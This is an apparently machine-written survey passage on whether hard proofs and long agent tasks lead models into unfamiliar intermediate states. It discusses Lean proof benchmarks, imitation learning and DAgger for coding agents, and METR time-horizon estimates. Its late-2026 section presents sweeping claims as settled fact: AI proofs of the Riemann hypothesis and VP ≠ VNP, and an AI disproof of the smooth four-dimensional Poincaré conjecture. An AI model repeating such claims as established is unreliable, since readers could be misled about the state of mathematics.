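Gradual self-training therefore needs a supply of problems that are only slightly harder than the last ones, and a way to remove most of the wrong answers. Slightly harder addition problems are easy to produce, because anyone can write down a sum with one more digit. In theorem proving, a proof-checking program can reject wrong answers far more reliably than a vote can, but it is much less clear which theorems are only slightly harder than a given one.

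## Do harder proofs contain steps that easier proofs do not?

A proof can be hard because it is long, or because it depends on an idea that is difficult to find. Multiplying out (x + 1)⁸ takes longer than multiplying out (x + 1)³, but the work is the same. The proof that the first n odd numbers always add up to a perfect square, as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, is only two lines of school algebra, but it depends on thinking of a stronger claim to prove. The usual method is induction, which means showing that the claim holds for n = 1 and that whenever it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. Induction doesn't work on the claim as stated, because knowing that the sum is a square doesn't tell us that adding the next odd number will give another one. It works if we prove the stronger claim that the sum is exactly n², because the next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)².

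A proof that only gets longer can cause lookup and history shifts, and also a content shift if its formulas grow. Inventing a lemma is closer to a choice shift, because there are infinitely many statements one could try to prove next. The lemma may also be an unfamiliar object that later steps use.

### Steps that a computer can check

Many of the experiments on proofs use Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A Lean proof is a series of commands called *tactics*. Each tactic changes the *proof state*, which lists the available facts and the remaining goals. The table shows a proof of "if p, then p or q".

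| Tactic | Available facts | Remaining goal |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | none | if p, then p or q |
| Assume the "if" part | p | p or q |
| Prove the left side of the "or" | p | p |
| Use the assumption | p | none |

Lean would also have accepted a tactic that chose the right-hand side of the "or". That would have left q as the goal, which doesn't follow from p. So Lean guarantees that a step is legal, but not that the remaining goal can be proved.

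The proof state contains what Lean needs to check the next tactic, so it is an unusually clear example of an intermediate state. But its formulas can be of any length, so it doesn't meet Xiao and Liu's condition that a step have finitely many possible inputs. A tactic can also cite any lemma in a large library.

### When proofs only get longer

*Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) tests what happens when proofs get longer but need no new ideas. Its dataset, PITA, contains more than 23 million statements of propositional logic, which joins simple claims with words such as "and", "or" and "if". A search program wrote a Lean proof for each true statement by trying the possible tactics in a fixed order and backtracking when one failed. For a false statement, the "proof" is the record of a search that tried every option without success. A model that imitates this program makes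 no real choices, because the program's rules determine every line.

The researchers fine-tuned existing models to decide whether a statement is true. Some models wrote out the proof before answering, and others answered immediately. The researchers trained the models on statements with proofs up to the median length for their family, then tested them on statements with longer proofs.

The families differ in *breadth*, the number of different statements of a given size, and in *depth*, the number of proof states a proof passes through. The deepest family is based on the pigeonhole principle, by which three pigeons can't occupy two holes without sharing. In this version, each pigeon may use only certain holes and sharing counts only for some pairs of pigeons, so many of the statements are false. The table gives average results for Qwen2.5-Coder, using the 7-billion-parameter model for the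 pigeonhole family and the 32-billion-parameter model for the others.

| Family | Shape | Correct, answering at once | Correct, writing the proof first | Proof writer gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds of statement | broad, shallow | 78.6% | 88.3% | 2.3% |
| Only "if … then" | broad, fairly shallow | 34.8% | 76.4% | 1.9% |
| Whether p is in a list joined by "or" | narrow | 100% | 96.6% | 3.0% |
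| Pigeonhole | narrow, deep | 83.4% | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Writing the proof improved results on the broad families but lowered them by nearly 50 percentage points on the pigeonhole statements. Gemma and Llama models showed the same pattern.

About half of the pigeonhole runs reached the limit of 32,000 tokens without an answer, which counted as a failure, and these runs caused most of the loss. Of the runs that gave an answer, about 72% were right. If the unfinished runs had been right equally often, the gap would have shrunk from 47 points to about 11. That estimate is probably too generous, since the unfinished runs are likely to include the hardest statements, but it suggests that the model failed mainly by not finishing rather than by reasoning its way to a wrong answer.

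One bad step can still keep a run from ending. In an example from Tong and colleagues, the model reproduced the correct proof for several thousand tokens, then numbered a proof state 100 instead of 59. It then followed a different path and was still writing when it reached the limit. The error was in bookkeeping, not logic, much like those of the models that lost their place in the coin puzzle. High state numbers don't always cause errors. On one statement from the broadest family, a model numbered its states correctly up to 7, although no proof in its training had gone past 4.

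The researchers also replayed some of the proofs in Lean. For 100 of the longer pigeonhole statements, an average of 82% of the steps came before the first invalid one, but only 37 proofs were entirely valid. On the "if … then" statements, a model answered 59 of 100 correctly, but only 23 of those answers followed from correct working.

Part of the proof writer's advantage on "if … then" statements comes from the mix of true and false statements rather than from steps. In that family, 99% of the training statements were true, compared with 14% of the test statements, so a model that answers at once can learn to answer "true" nearly every time. If true and false statements count equally, that model scores 59% and the proof writer scores between 67% and 70%, which reduces the lead from 42 points to about 10. The same correction makes the pigeonhole result more convincing. Answering "false"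 every time would have scored 87% there, more than either model, but the model that answered at once got every true statement right and 81% of the false ones, so it wasn't doing that.

### Why writing more can help and hurt

Tong and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a task simple enough to analyze mathematically. Symbols are arranged in separate chains, and a small transformer has to decide whether two symbols belong to the same chain. It trains on pairs that are close together and is tested on pairs that are further apart. When it answers immediately, its accuracy on distant pairs falls roughly with the square of the number of chains.

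The other version first lists every symbol in the second symbol's chain, then checks whether the first symbol is among them. A distant pair produces the same kind of list as a close pair, but with the symbols in a different order, which this network ignores. Writing out the steps therefore makes distant pairs resemble the training pairs. The researchers prove that if the network gets every training pair right, it also gets every distant pair right.

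A longer list makes the final check harder, though. The network represents each symbol by H random numbers and averages the L symbols in its text. If the first symbol reappears in the list, it counts twice in this average, which changes the variance of each number from 1/L to (L + 2)/L². The difference becomes harder to detect as L grows. In an idealized version with new random numbers for every example, the researchers' bound implies that

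accuracy ≤ 1/2 + √(H/2) / (2L)

With H = 512, accuracy can be at most 90% for 20 symbols and 58% for 100. This limit also applies at training lengths, so it comes from the difficulty of the lookup itself rather than from a lookup shift. It probably isn't the main cause of the pigeonhole failures, since those came mostly from runs that didn't end.

### Hundreds of easy gaps

A longer proof can have easier steps. ProofGrid, the benchmark in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, includes a task in which the model fills gaps in a correct proof. The standard set has 200 proofs with a median length of about 40 lines. A further set has 50 proofs, with medians of 399 lines and 45 gaps.

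A simple automatic prover wrote the long proofs and repeated the same patterns, so a missing line often has a close counterpart a few lines away. In GPT-5.4's correct solutions, the median gap needed only one line. The researchers consider these gaps easier to fill than those in the short proofs.

The models nevertheless completed far fewer of the long proofs. GPT-5.2's score fell from 93% on the short set to 35% on the long one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 92% to 25%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score on the short set, 94%, but completed none of the long proofs and gave no meaningful answer for about half of them. GPT-5.4 did best on the long set, with 51%.

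One incorrectly filled gap can make a whole proof wrong, so a model could get these scores even if no step were unfamiliar. If a model fills each gap correctly with probability 0.985, it will complete a proof with 45 gaps about 51% of the time, which matches GPT-5.4's score. Within the long set, the researchers found no clear relation between a proof's length and whether a model completed it. They suspect that the size of the gaps matters more. But at the same error rate, going from 45 gaps to 60 would only lower the success rate from 51% to 40%, a difference that could easily be missed with only 50 proofs.

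A related task hides single formulas and rule names throughout a proof. In the standard version, 16% of the inference steps are completely hidden, compared with 0.1% in the long version. The researchers made steady progress when they tried some of the long proofs by hand, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 98% on the standard version to 34% on the long one.

ProofGrid also provides more direct evidence that models were capable of getting some of their wrong steps right. Models often wrote an invalid inference in a proof and then rejected the same inference when they saw it on its own. This suggests that the surrounding proof contributed to the errors, though it doesn't prove that the models could have written the right step, because recognizing a mistake is easier than avoiding one.

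### Arithmetic inside a proof

Some proofs contain the same kind of arithmetic that caused trouble in long multiplication. For example, to show that 2x² − 8x + 11 is never negative, we can write it as 2(x − 2)² + 3. A square can't be negative, so neither can the sum. The same method works for many such expressions, but each needs its own numbers, and writing 4 instead of 3 here would make the equation false.

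Zhou and Li (2026), in *SCOPE*, measured how much errors of this kind matter. They trained a small language model, with 135 million parameters, to plan and write Lean proofs of three types: formulas proved by induction, inequalities like the one above, and facts about divisibility. On 20 new problems from the same generators as the training data, the model wrote each integer in the proof correctly with a probability of about 0.79. A proof contained 14.9 integers on average. If errors are independent and every integer matters, the chance that a proof is valid is

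0.79¹⁴·⁹ ≈ 0.03

So about 3% of the proofs should survive, or 0.6 out of 20. One did, which is consistent with the prediction, but this is far too little data to confirm it.

Zhou and Li tested the formula further by deliberately changing integers in 2,617 correct proofs. Of their samples, 55.8% remained valid, close to the 53.0% that the formula predicts. The small excess came from numbers that can change without invalidating the proof, such as the multiplier 2 in some proofs of the kind above. This confirms that one wrong number usually makes a proof invalid. It doesn't show that a model's own errors are independent, because the researchers introduced these errors independently.

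On the main test of 218 problems, the model planned the right sequence of steps 117 times, but none of the proofs it wrote directly were valid. On the sum-of-squares inequalities, which made up 181 of the problems, its accuracy per integer was 0.09, down from 0.79. The drop could reflect a content shift, since the researchers had removed problems that overlapped too much with the training data, or it could reflect harder calculations, so it doesn't show that the numbers were unfamiliar.

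Zhou and Li then had the model choose only the steps and their inputs, while ordinary software did the calculations and wrote the proof. The number of valid proofs rose from 0 to 117. Similarly, Codex did much better on GSM-hard when a Python program did the arithmetic.

The 101 remaining failures had a simpler cause. They all began at the last step, where the model had to classify the number left after subtracting the squares, like the 3 in the example. The software had already calculated this number, but the model was given the value from one step earlier. Giving it the current value raised the number of valid proofs to 191. A step can therefore seem too hard for a model when the actual problem is a necessary fact missing from the state it receives.

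We can't infer from a model this small how often a current frontier model miscopies a number. But if a proof has 15 essential integers, any model needs about 99.3% accuracy on each to get 90% of such proofs right.

### One step or the whole theorem?

One can test whether the steps of hard proofs are themselves hard by giving them to a model one at a time. Xie, Hui and colleagues (2026) did this in *ProofGap* with 3,015 exercises from a university textbook on mathematical analysis, the theory behind calculus. They split the written solutions into 26,116 gaps, about nine per exercise. For each gap, the model receives the earlier results and the next statement in the solution, and has to prove that statement in Lean.

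With eight attempts at each problem, three small models specialized in Lean proofs (7 or 8 billion parameters) solved 32% to 35% of the gaps but only 3% to 4% of the complete exercises. The researchers also tested larger general-purpose models on 280 gaps and the exercises they came from.

| Model | Gaps solved | Complete exercises solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 87.9% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 13.9% |
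| Kimi K3 | 81.1% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.0% | 3.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B (specialized) | 39.3% | 7.1% |

The best models could prove most individual steps in exercises that they usually couldn't complete, but the steps vary in length. GPT-5.6-sol proved every step whose reference proof takes one or two lines in Lean, and 60% of those whose proof takes 16 or more. GLM-5.2's success rate fell from 97% on the short steps to 11% on the long ones. A step that an author covers in one sentence can require a substantial proof of its own, so failing at it doesn't necessarily mean that any basic step within that proof was unfamiliar to the model.

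A comparison of two topics suggests that accumulating errors don't fully explain the low scores on complete exercises. Exercises on functions and limits average just under eight gaps, as do exercises on integrals. GPT-5.6-sol solved 95% of the sampled gaps in the first topic and 90% in the second. If an exercise were just a series of such gaps, the model should have completed about 68% of the exercises on functions and limits and 44% of those on integrals. It completed 55% and 2.5%. These figures are rough because each topic has only 40 exercises, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large shortfall on integrals.

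A likely reason is that each gap states the result that the model should prove next. In a complete exercise, the model has to think of these intermediate results itself, and integrals often depend on finding a useful substitution or rearrangement. This would make it harder to choose steps, but it isn't necessarily a choice shift, since we don't know how many similar exercises were in the models' training data.

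The test conditions also contribute to the difference. Each attempt could use at most 8,192 tokens, whether the task was a one-line gap or a complete exercise. This limit may have hurt general-purpose models that write a lot of reasoning before the proof. It might explain why Goedel-Prover completed more exercises than GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro despite doing much worse on the gaps.

A model also doesn't need to follow the textbook's proof, so a step that looks unavoidable there may be unnecessary. When one of the small models proved a complete exercise, it had solved only 75% to 79% of that exercise's gaps on average. Either it found a different proof, or it was lucky on the complete proof and unlucky on some of the gaps.

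### When the missing piece is a lemma

*RLMEval* (Poiroux, Bosselut and Kunčak, 2025) examined the value of a helpful lemma more directly. It collected 613 theorems from six Lean projects, including one on Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians working on such projects usually prove many small technical lemmas on the way to each main result. *RLMEval* tested models on the main theorems with and without these lemmas.

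The best model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, proved 14.7% of the theorems with the lemmas and 8.8% without them, given 128 attempts at each. That is about 36 more theorems with the lemmas, even though they gave the model more text to search. This shows that finding intermediate results is a real obstacle. But the lemmas both supply an idea and shorten what remains to be proved, and we can't tell from this test which of these helped more.

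Even with the lemmas, the models failed to prove more than 85% of the theorems. With a mathematician's informal proof instead, success rose only from 8.8% to 10.3%. Knowing the plan was therefore not enough for these models, though some of the informal proofs were too brief to follow without knowledge of the project. These are small models from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The comparison is still useful because it changes the available lemmas while keeping the theorems the same.

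### The AI proofs of late 2026

AI can now produce harder proofs than its low scores on textbook exercises suggest. In November 2026, AI contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely related to the distribution of prime numbers. In the same month, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The theorem implies that no method can compute the permanent of a matrix with only polynomially many additions and multiplications. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that both proofs come with Lean versions.

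Other results involve new mathematical objects. According to *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026), an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

No one had proved these statements before, so the systems can't have copied the complete proofs from their training data. No earlier proof could have shown that the new spheres have this property either. So it is no longer plausible that unfamiliar intermediate states always stop an AI system, as numbers with more digits stopped the fine-tuned GPT-3 in long multiplication.

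It is less clear how unfamiliar the individual steps were. A proof of an old conjecture may combine hundreds of known lemmas in an order that nobody had tried. The achievement would then lie mainly in choosing the steps, most of which could be familiar. Familiar steps can also apply to a new mathematical object. The finished proof shows which steps worked, but not how many others the system tried first or how much people guided the search.

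Search and machine checking could explain a good deal of the success. Liu and colleagues' formula for checking and retrying shows why. Suppose that a proof needs 1,000 steps, that a model gets each step right in only one attempt out of ten, and that the attempts are independent. If a checker rejects every wrong attempt and the model may try each step up to 100 times, the chance of completing the proof is

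(1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97

This takes about 10,000 attempts on average. Without a checker, the model would need to get each step right 99.997% of the time to do equally well.

Real provers also benefit from repeated attempts, though not as much. On the 280 exercises in ProofGap, GPT-5.6-sol's success rate rose from 13.0% with one attempt to 21.4% with eight. Poiroux and colleagues found that the gains shrank noticeably as the number of attempts grew. Attempts at the same theorem aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands it once will often misunderstand it again. More attempts also won't help if a model never writes the right step, as nearly happened with some positions in Checkers Jumping.

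The calculation also assumes that the checker can recognize the right step. Lean can do this for a gap in ProofGap, where the model is given the statement to prove. When the model has to choose its own lemmas, Lean can confirm that each one is true but not that it will be useful. In the odd-number example, Lean would accept a proof that the sum is always positive, even though this doesn't help find the formula. To find n², a system needs either a good way to choose what to try or a search large enough to reach it by trial and error.

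A Lean version of a proof also doesn't show that Lean helped to find it. The system may have found the argument in ordinary mathematical language and translated it afterward, in which case Lean's check shows only that the proof is correct. If Lean rejected wrong steps during the search, the model could have found the proof even if it often makes mistakes on unfamiliar states. If the model wrote most of the argument without this help, its individual steps must have been far more reliable.

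## Do long agent tasks lead into unfamiliar states?

A Lean proof state contains everything the next tactic depends on. An agent's state is much larger. When a coding agent fixes a bug, its next action depends on the text so far, the files, the installed software and any programs it has left running. The agent can change all of these.

Suppose a shop's website shows some delivery dates a day late because its time zone is set wrong. The agent blames the date-formatting function and makes it subtract a day. Now the dates that were right are a day early, tests that used to pass fail, and the agent has to explain failures the original bug never caused. An expert who went straight to the time-zone setting would never have seen this version of the code.

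In long multiplication, a wrong digit affects the values that depend on it but leaves the original numbers unchanged. An agent's mistake can change the problem itself, for example when a bad edit breaks the code it is working on. Deleting the history, which helped with some kinds of history shift, wouldn't undo that edit. The resulting state can also be unfamiliar in several ways at once, because the broken code is new content, the agent has more files and test results to search, and the text includes the agent's own mistakes.

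### Why mistakes can grow with the square of the length

*Imitation learning* trains a learner to copy an expert's actions. If the learner trains only on the expert's runs, its mistakes can lead it to states that are not in its training data, much as in exposure bias. This *covariate shift* is a step-level distribution shift that the learner's own actions cause.

Suppose that the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step as long as it stays in the expert's states. In the worst case, its first mistake takes it somewhere it knows nothing about, and every later step is wrong too. Step t is then wrong if the learner slipped at any step up to t, which has a probability of at most tε. Over a task of T steps, the expected number of wrong steps is at most

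ε + 2ε + … + Tε = εT(T + 1) / 2

This grows with the square of T. Now suppose the learner has also practised in the states its own mistakes lead to, and its error rate there is also ε. Each step is then wrong with probability ε whatever came before, so the expected number of wrong steps is only εT. The table gives exact values for ε = 1%.

| Steps in the task | Expected wrong steps, learner never recovers | Expected wrong steps, learner recovers at once |
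|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 1.97 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 7.23 | 0.4 |
| 80 | 25.3 | 0.8 |

Both learners have the same 45% chance of getting through 80 steps without a mistake. If a single mistake ruins the task, they succeed at the same rate, which falls as pⁿ. Training a learner on its own states helps only when later steps can make up for earlier mistakes.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a way to get this training. Their method, *DAgger* (Dataset Aggregation), lets the learner act, at first sharing control with the expert. In every state they reach, the expert records what it would do next. The learner trains on these records and all the earlier ones, then acts again with less help. DAgger did better than previous approaches at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super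 Mario Bros.

The linear result assumes that the expert knows what to do in the learner's worst states, that the learner can learn it, and that one mistake does limited damage. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file, even a perfect next action won't bring it back. Each of the εT expected mistakes could then spoil up to T later steps, so the growth can be quadratic again. The quadratic result is a worst case, since many mistakes lead to states where the learner still knows what to do.

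### Measuring the drift in coding agents

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, looked for covariate shift in agents that fix software bugs. These agents search files, edit code and run tests for up to 80 turns. The expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the students were two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that had already trained on the expert's runs.

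The researchers picked ten problems at random and generated 50 runs for each model. At every turn, they used an embedding model to convert the whole history into 4,096 numbers, with similar histories getting similar numbers. They then compared the students' histories with the expert's at the same turn, using the *Fréchet distance* between two bell curves. For a single number, this distance is

(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

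where m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the two groups and s₁ and s₂ their standard deviations. It is zero only if both the averages and the spreads match.

The distance between student and expert dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept rising after that. The distance between random subsets of the expert's own runs stayed very low, so ordinary variation between runs doesn't explain the rise.

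This is the most direct evidence of covariate shift in agents discussed here, but it comes from comparing two models at the same turn of the same tasks, so it doesn't show whether hard tasks contain unfamiliar steps. Showing that harder tasks lead into new states would require comparing the states in hard tasks with those in easy tasks, which might show the same drift, or with those in the training data.

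The distance also doesn't show whether the new states did any harm. Two programmers can fix a bug equally well in different ways, and their histories will still diverge as they work. The researchers didn't measure whether the students chose worse actions where the distance was larger. The estimate is also rough, because they fitted each 4,096-dimensional bell curve to only ten histories.

### Corrections from an expert

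If unfamiliar states cause errors, showing the student what to do in them should help. Lauffer and colleagues let the student start each task and had the expert take over at a random point in the first 30 turns. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug. The expert then found it and wrote, tested and submitted a fix. The researchers kept only runs whose final code passed the tests and trained the student only on the expert's part.

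They tested the students on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Compared with ordinary imitation, the corrections raised the success rate by a relative 14% for the smaller model and 13% for the larger. The larger model's success rate rose from about 34% when trained on 2,000 complete expert runs to 39% when trained on an even mix of complete and corrected runs.

The gain came from the expert's actions, not just from exposure to the student's states. When the researchers also trained the larger model on the student's part of each run, almost all of the improvement disappeared. Some of those parts contained bad habits, such as repeatedly reading the same file, even though the run eventually passed the tests.

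If the student most needs guidance where it has drifted furthest, later takeovers should help more. Success was 31.0% after training on takeovers in turns 0 to 6, 32.4% for turns 7 to 15 and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30. The order is as expected, but the largest gap is only eight problems out of 500, so it could easily be chance.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original method. Control switched at random between student and teacher within each run, with the student acting more often as training went on. The teacher supplied an action for every state, whichever of the two was in control. The table compares this method with other ways of training the same two students, using 466 of the SWE-bench Verified problems.

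| Training | Student with 4 billion parameters | Student with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Imitating the teacher's complete runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Student acts alone, teacher grades each token | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, with control changing turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

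The smaller student gained only half a percentage point over plain imitation when it acted alone and the teacher graded its tokens. Li and colleagues suggest that weak students go wrong so early that the teacher ends up grading hopeless runs. The student may therefore learn most from states where it has made a mistake but can still finish the task.

They also measured how far the student's choices differed from the teacher's in states the student had reached. This avoids a weakness of the Fréchet comparison because both models face the same state. With plain imitation, the difference fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as the student trained on more expert examples. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10.

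That pattern is hard to explain unless the student reaches states that the expert's runs don't cover. But the measurement is an average over whole runs, so it doesn't show whether the problem gets worse late in a task or on harder tasks. The student trained with DAgger also failed to solve about 70% of the problems. Among the failed fixes it submitted, an AI judge attributed nearly two-thirds to a wrong solution and about a fifth to editing the wrong file. Covariate shift may have contributed to these failures, but the model may also be too small to solve many of the problems.

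### Small changes that add up

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, which should remove the mismatch. In practice, the model usually changes several times while learning from each batch of attempts, so it learns from text that a slightly older version wrote.

Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, measured how this difference builds up. They divided each token's probability under the new version by its probability under the old one. These ratios stayed fairly stable along the text. The ratio for a state is the product of the ratios for all the tokens before it, and it moved further from 1 as the text got longer. For example, if every token is 0.1% more likely under the new version, a state is 2.7 times as likely after 1,000 tokens and 148 times as likely after 5,000.

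This shows how tiny differences at each step can produce very different distributions of states. But the experiments used mathematics and programming problems, with no environment for the model to change. The measure also counts every change of wording, even if it makes no difference to the next step, so a large ratio doesn't mean that the model will perform badly.

Correcting for the drift gave mixed evidence about whether it matters. The researchers' method averaged 41.0% accuracy on four mathematics contests, compared with 27.7% for GRPO, a common training method. However, another method that adjusts only for single tokens reached 40.5%. Multiplying all the token ratios together made training unstable, so the researchers used their geometric mean instead. In the example above, that mean stays at 1.001 however long the text gets. Their method therefore corrects for the average change per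 token and leaves out most of the change that accumulates across tokens.

### An environment can point out mistakes

Unlike someone who forgets to carry a 1 in a sum on paper, an agent that makes a mistake on a computer often gets an error message or a failed test, which it can use to return to a familiar state.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, saw this kind of progress when they read failed runs by older and newer models. The newer models were much better at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating it, but agents still struggled when feedback was unclear or they had to seek out information. Sinha and colleagues still found failed runs on other benchmarks (ALFWorld, WebShop and GAIA) that resembled self-conditioning.

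More recent agents can use feedback for many hours. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed laboratory, has 134 tasks in areas such as science, software and theorem proving, and gives agents at least 12 hours for each. Agents can test their work locally and submit it to a separate judge, which returns scores or comments. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours and 51.3 after twelve. On smaller sets of tasks, agents kept improving during runs of 28 and 72 hours.

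These figures record the best result so far, which can't fall, so they would rise even if the agent were only guessing. The researchers therefore gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, both as one continuous run and as six separate two-hour runs that each started from nothing. It scored 43.0 in the continuous run, while the best result from the six separate runs averaged 36.1. If a long history mainly led the agent into states it couldn't handle, the separate runs should have scored higher.

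But the continuous run also kept its files, so later hours could build on earlier work. This benefit may have outweighed some harm from the long history. Another test suggests that the history itself was useful. With the same access to files, a version that could use up to a million tokens of context scored 5.8 points more after two hours than one limited to 200,000, and 4.4 points more after twelve. Cao and Xie's model did better with less history, but its multiplication problems were unrelated, so the earlier ones contained nothing useful for solving later ones.

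One run shows how such tasks differ from a chain in which every step must be right. GPT-5.5 had to reproduce a published analysis of gravitational waves detected from two merging black holes. It submitted 224 versions, and only 27 of them improved its best score by at least 0.1 points. Still, the score rose from 42.8 to 67.0, because the agent could keep its best version and discard the rest. The formula pⁿ doesn't apply here, since a failed attempt takes time but doesn't undo earlier progress.

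Newer models also learn faster within a run. On 18 tasks where models started at similar levels, the gain over two hours grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. *EdgeBench* reports that learning speed at the frontier doubles roughly every three months. The newer models sometimes submitted work more often, but a larger share of their submissions also led to improvements.

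### Longer and longer tasks

METR's *time horizon* measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete by how long they take a human expert. A two-hour time horizon means the agent should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. Time horizon differs from horizon length, which counts a model's own steps. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A typical long task is like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a long task.

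| Model | METR's estimate published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | spring 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about one work week |

The last figure comes from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports this figure and a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. METR changed its set of tasks over this period, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

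The growth in time horizons is much more certain than any single estimate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the older task set had few very long tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that different treatments of the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between people could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times longer or shorter.

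This growth rules out any fixed limit of a few hours beyond which unfamiliar states always make an agent fail, but long tasks may still contain unfamiliar states. Developers may have trained newer models on longer tasks, which would have made the states in them familiar, or the models may have become better at handling new ones. A lower error rate per step would also lengthen the horizon, even if the models handled unfamiliar states the same way as before.

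METR's update also included work that a program can't easily check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes one such test, in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers found none of the evaluations useful. Choosing a good research question resembles a choice shift, because the question's value may not become clear for months. But the models may also have had too little training in this kind of work, whether the tasks were short or long, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of task length.

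### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

If agents drift into ever less familiar states, they should fail more often per hour as a task goes on. Ord's half-life model, which he later withdrew, assumed a constant rate. If h is the 50% time horizon, the probability of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. Ord calculated from this formula that an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizon, so the formula somewhat overestimated reliability on short tasks.

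The more flexible curve that changed Ord's mind is the *Weibull* curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the timescale and k the shape. The failure rate is constant if k = 1, falls over time if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Ord reports k values of around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, the 50% horizon is 6.6 times as long as the 80% horizon, a ratio slightly beyond the range Kwa and colleagues measured.

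The estimated 99% horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. For an agent with a five-hour horizon, the constant-rate model gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while the Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives about 16 seconds. METR's curve gives a 99% horizon roughly 20 times longer than the Weibull curve, and Ord notes that the data are insufficient to determine which is right.

Neither curve shows what happens within a task, because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run were a fair coin toss, six runs of a task would all end the same way only about 3% of the time. Much of the agent's failure therefore depends on which task it gets rather than on random slips. Some of the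 tasks it always fails may contain steps unlike its training, but they may also be too hard for it.

Zhao used repeated runs to avoid this problem. If each task has its own constant rate of failure, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task with the same rate, because either way the agent has to work for two hours without failing. If the rate rises during a task, the second hour carries a higher risk of failure than the first, so succeeding twice at the short task is easier than succeeding once at the long one.

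None of Zhao's main analyses of METR's data clearly pointed to a falling rate. The main analysis pointed to a rising rate for all five of the most capable models in METR's older data and for nine of ten models in the newer data. When Zhao used only tasks that people had timed, the analysis didn't point to a rising rate for any of those ten. The evidence against a falling rate is therefore stronger than the evidence for a rising one, but neither is conclusive.

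The method also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao's arithmetic experiments show that this can be false. In one experiment, among Qwen3-8B's runs that were correct through step 18, 1.8% failed in steps 19 to 24 when the task ended at step 24, and 13.4% failed in those steps when the same task continued to step 48. If long agent tasks have the same effect, METR's data would seem to show a rising failure rate even if the rate within each task were constant.

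Another of Zhao's experiments suggests how to separate the effect of late steps from the effect of long tasks. When the model received steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value, its failure rate for each block of six steps was between 1.4% and 4.6%. This was about the same as when the task consisted of only the first 24 steps, so the later steps were no harder in themselves.

One could test agents in the same way, using two versions of a software task with the same first stage, one of which continues for several more stages. If agents complete the first stage less often in the longer version, the length of the task is making familiar work harder. One could then start one fresh agent from a correct halfway point and another from the files an earlier agent left behind. This would help show whether later failures come from the work itself or from the state the earlier agent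 created. METR's data can't provide this comparison because they record only whether an agent completed the whole task.

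## Is it enough to supervise the easy steps?

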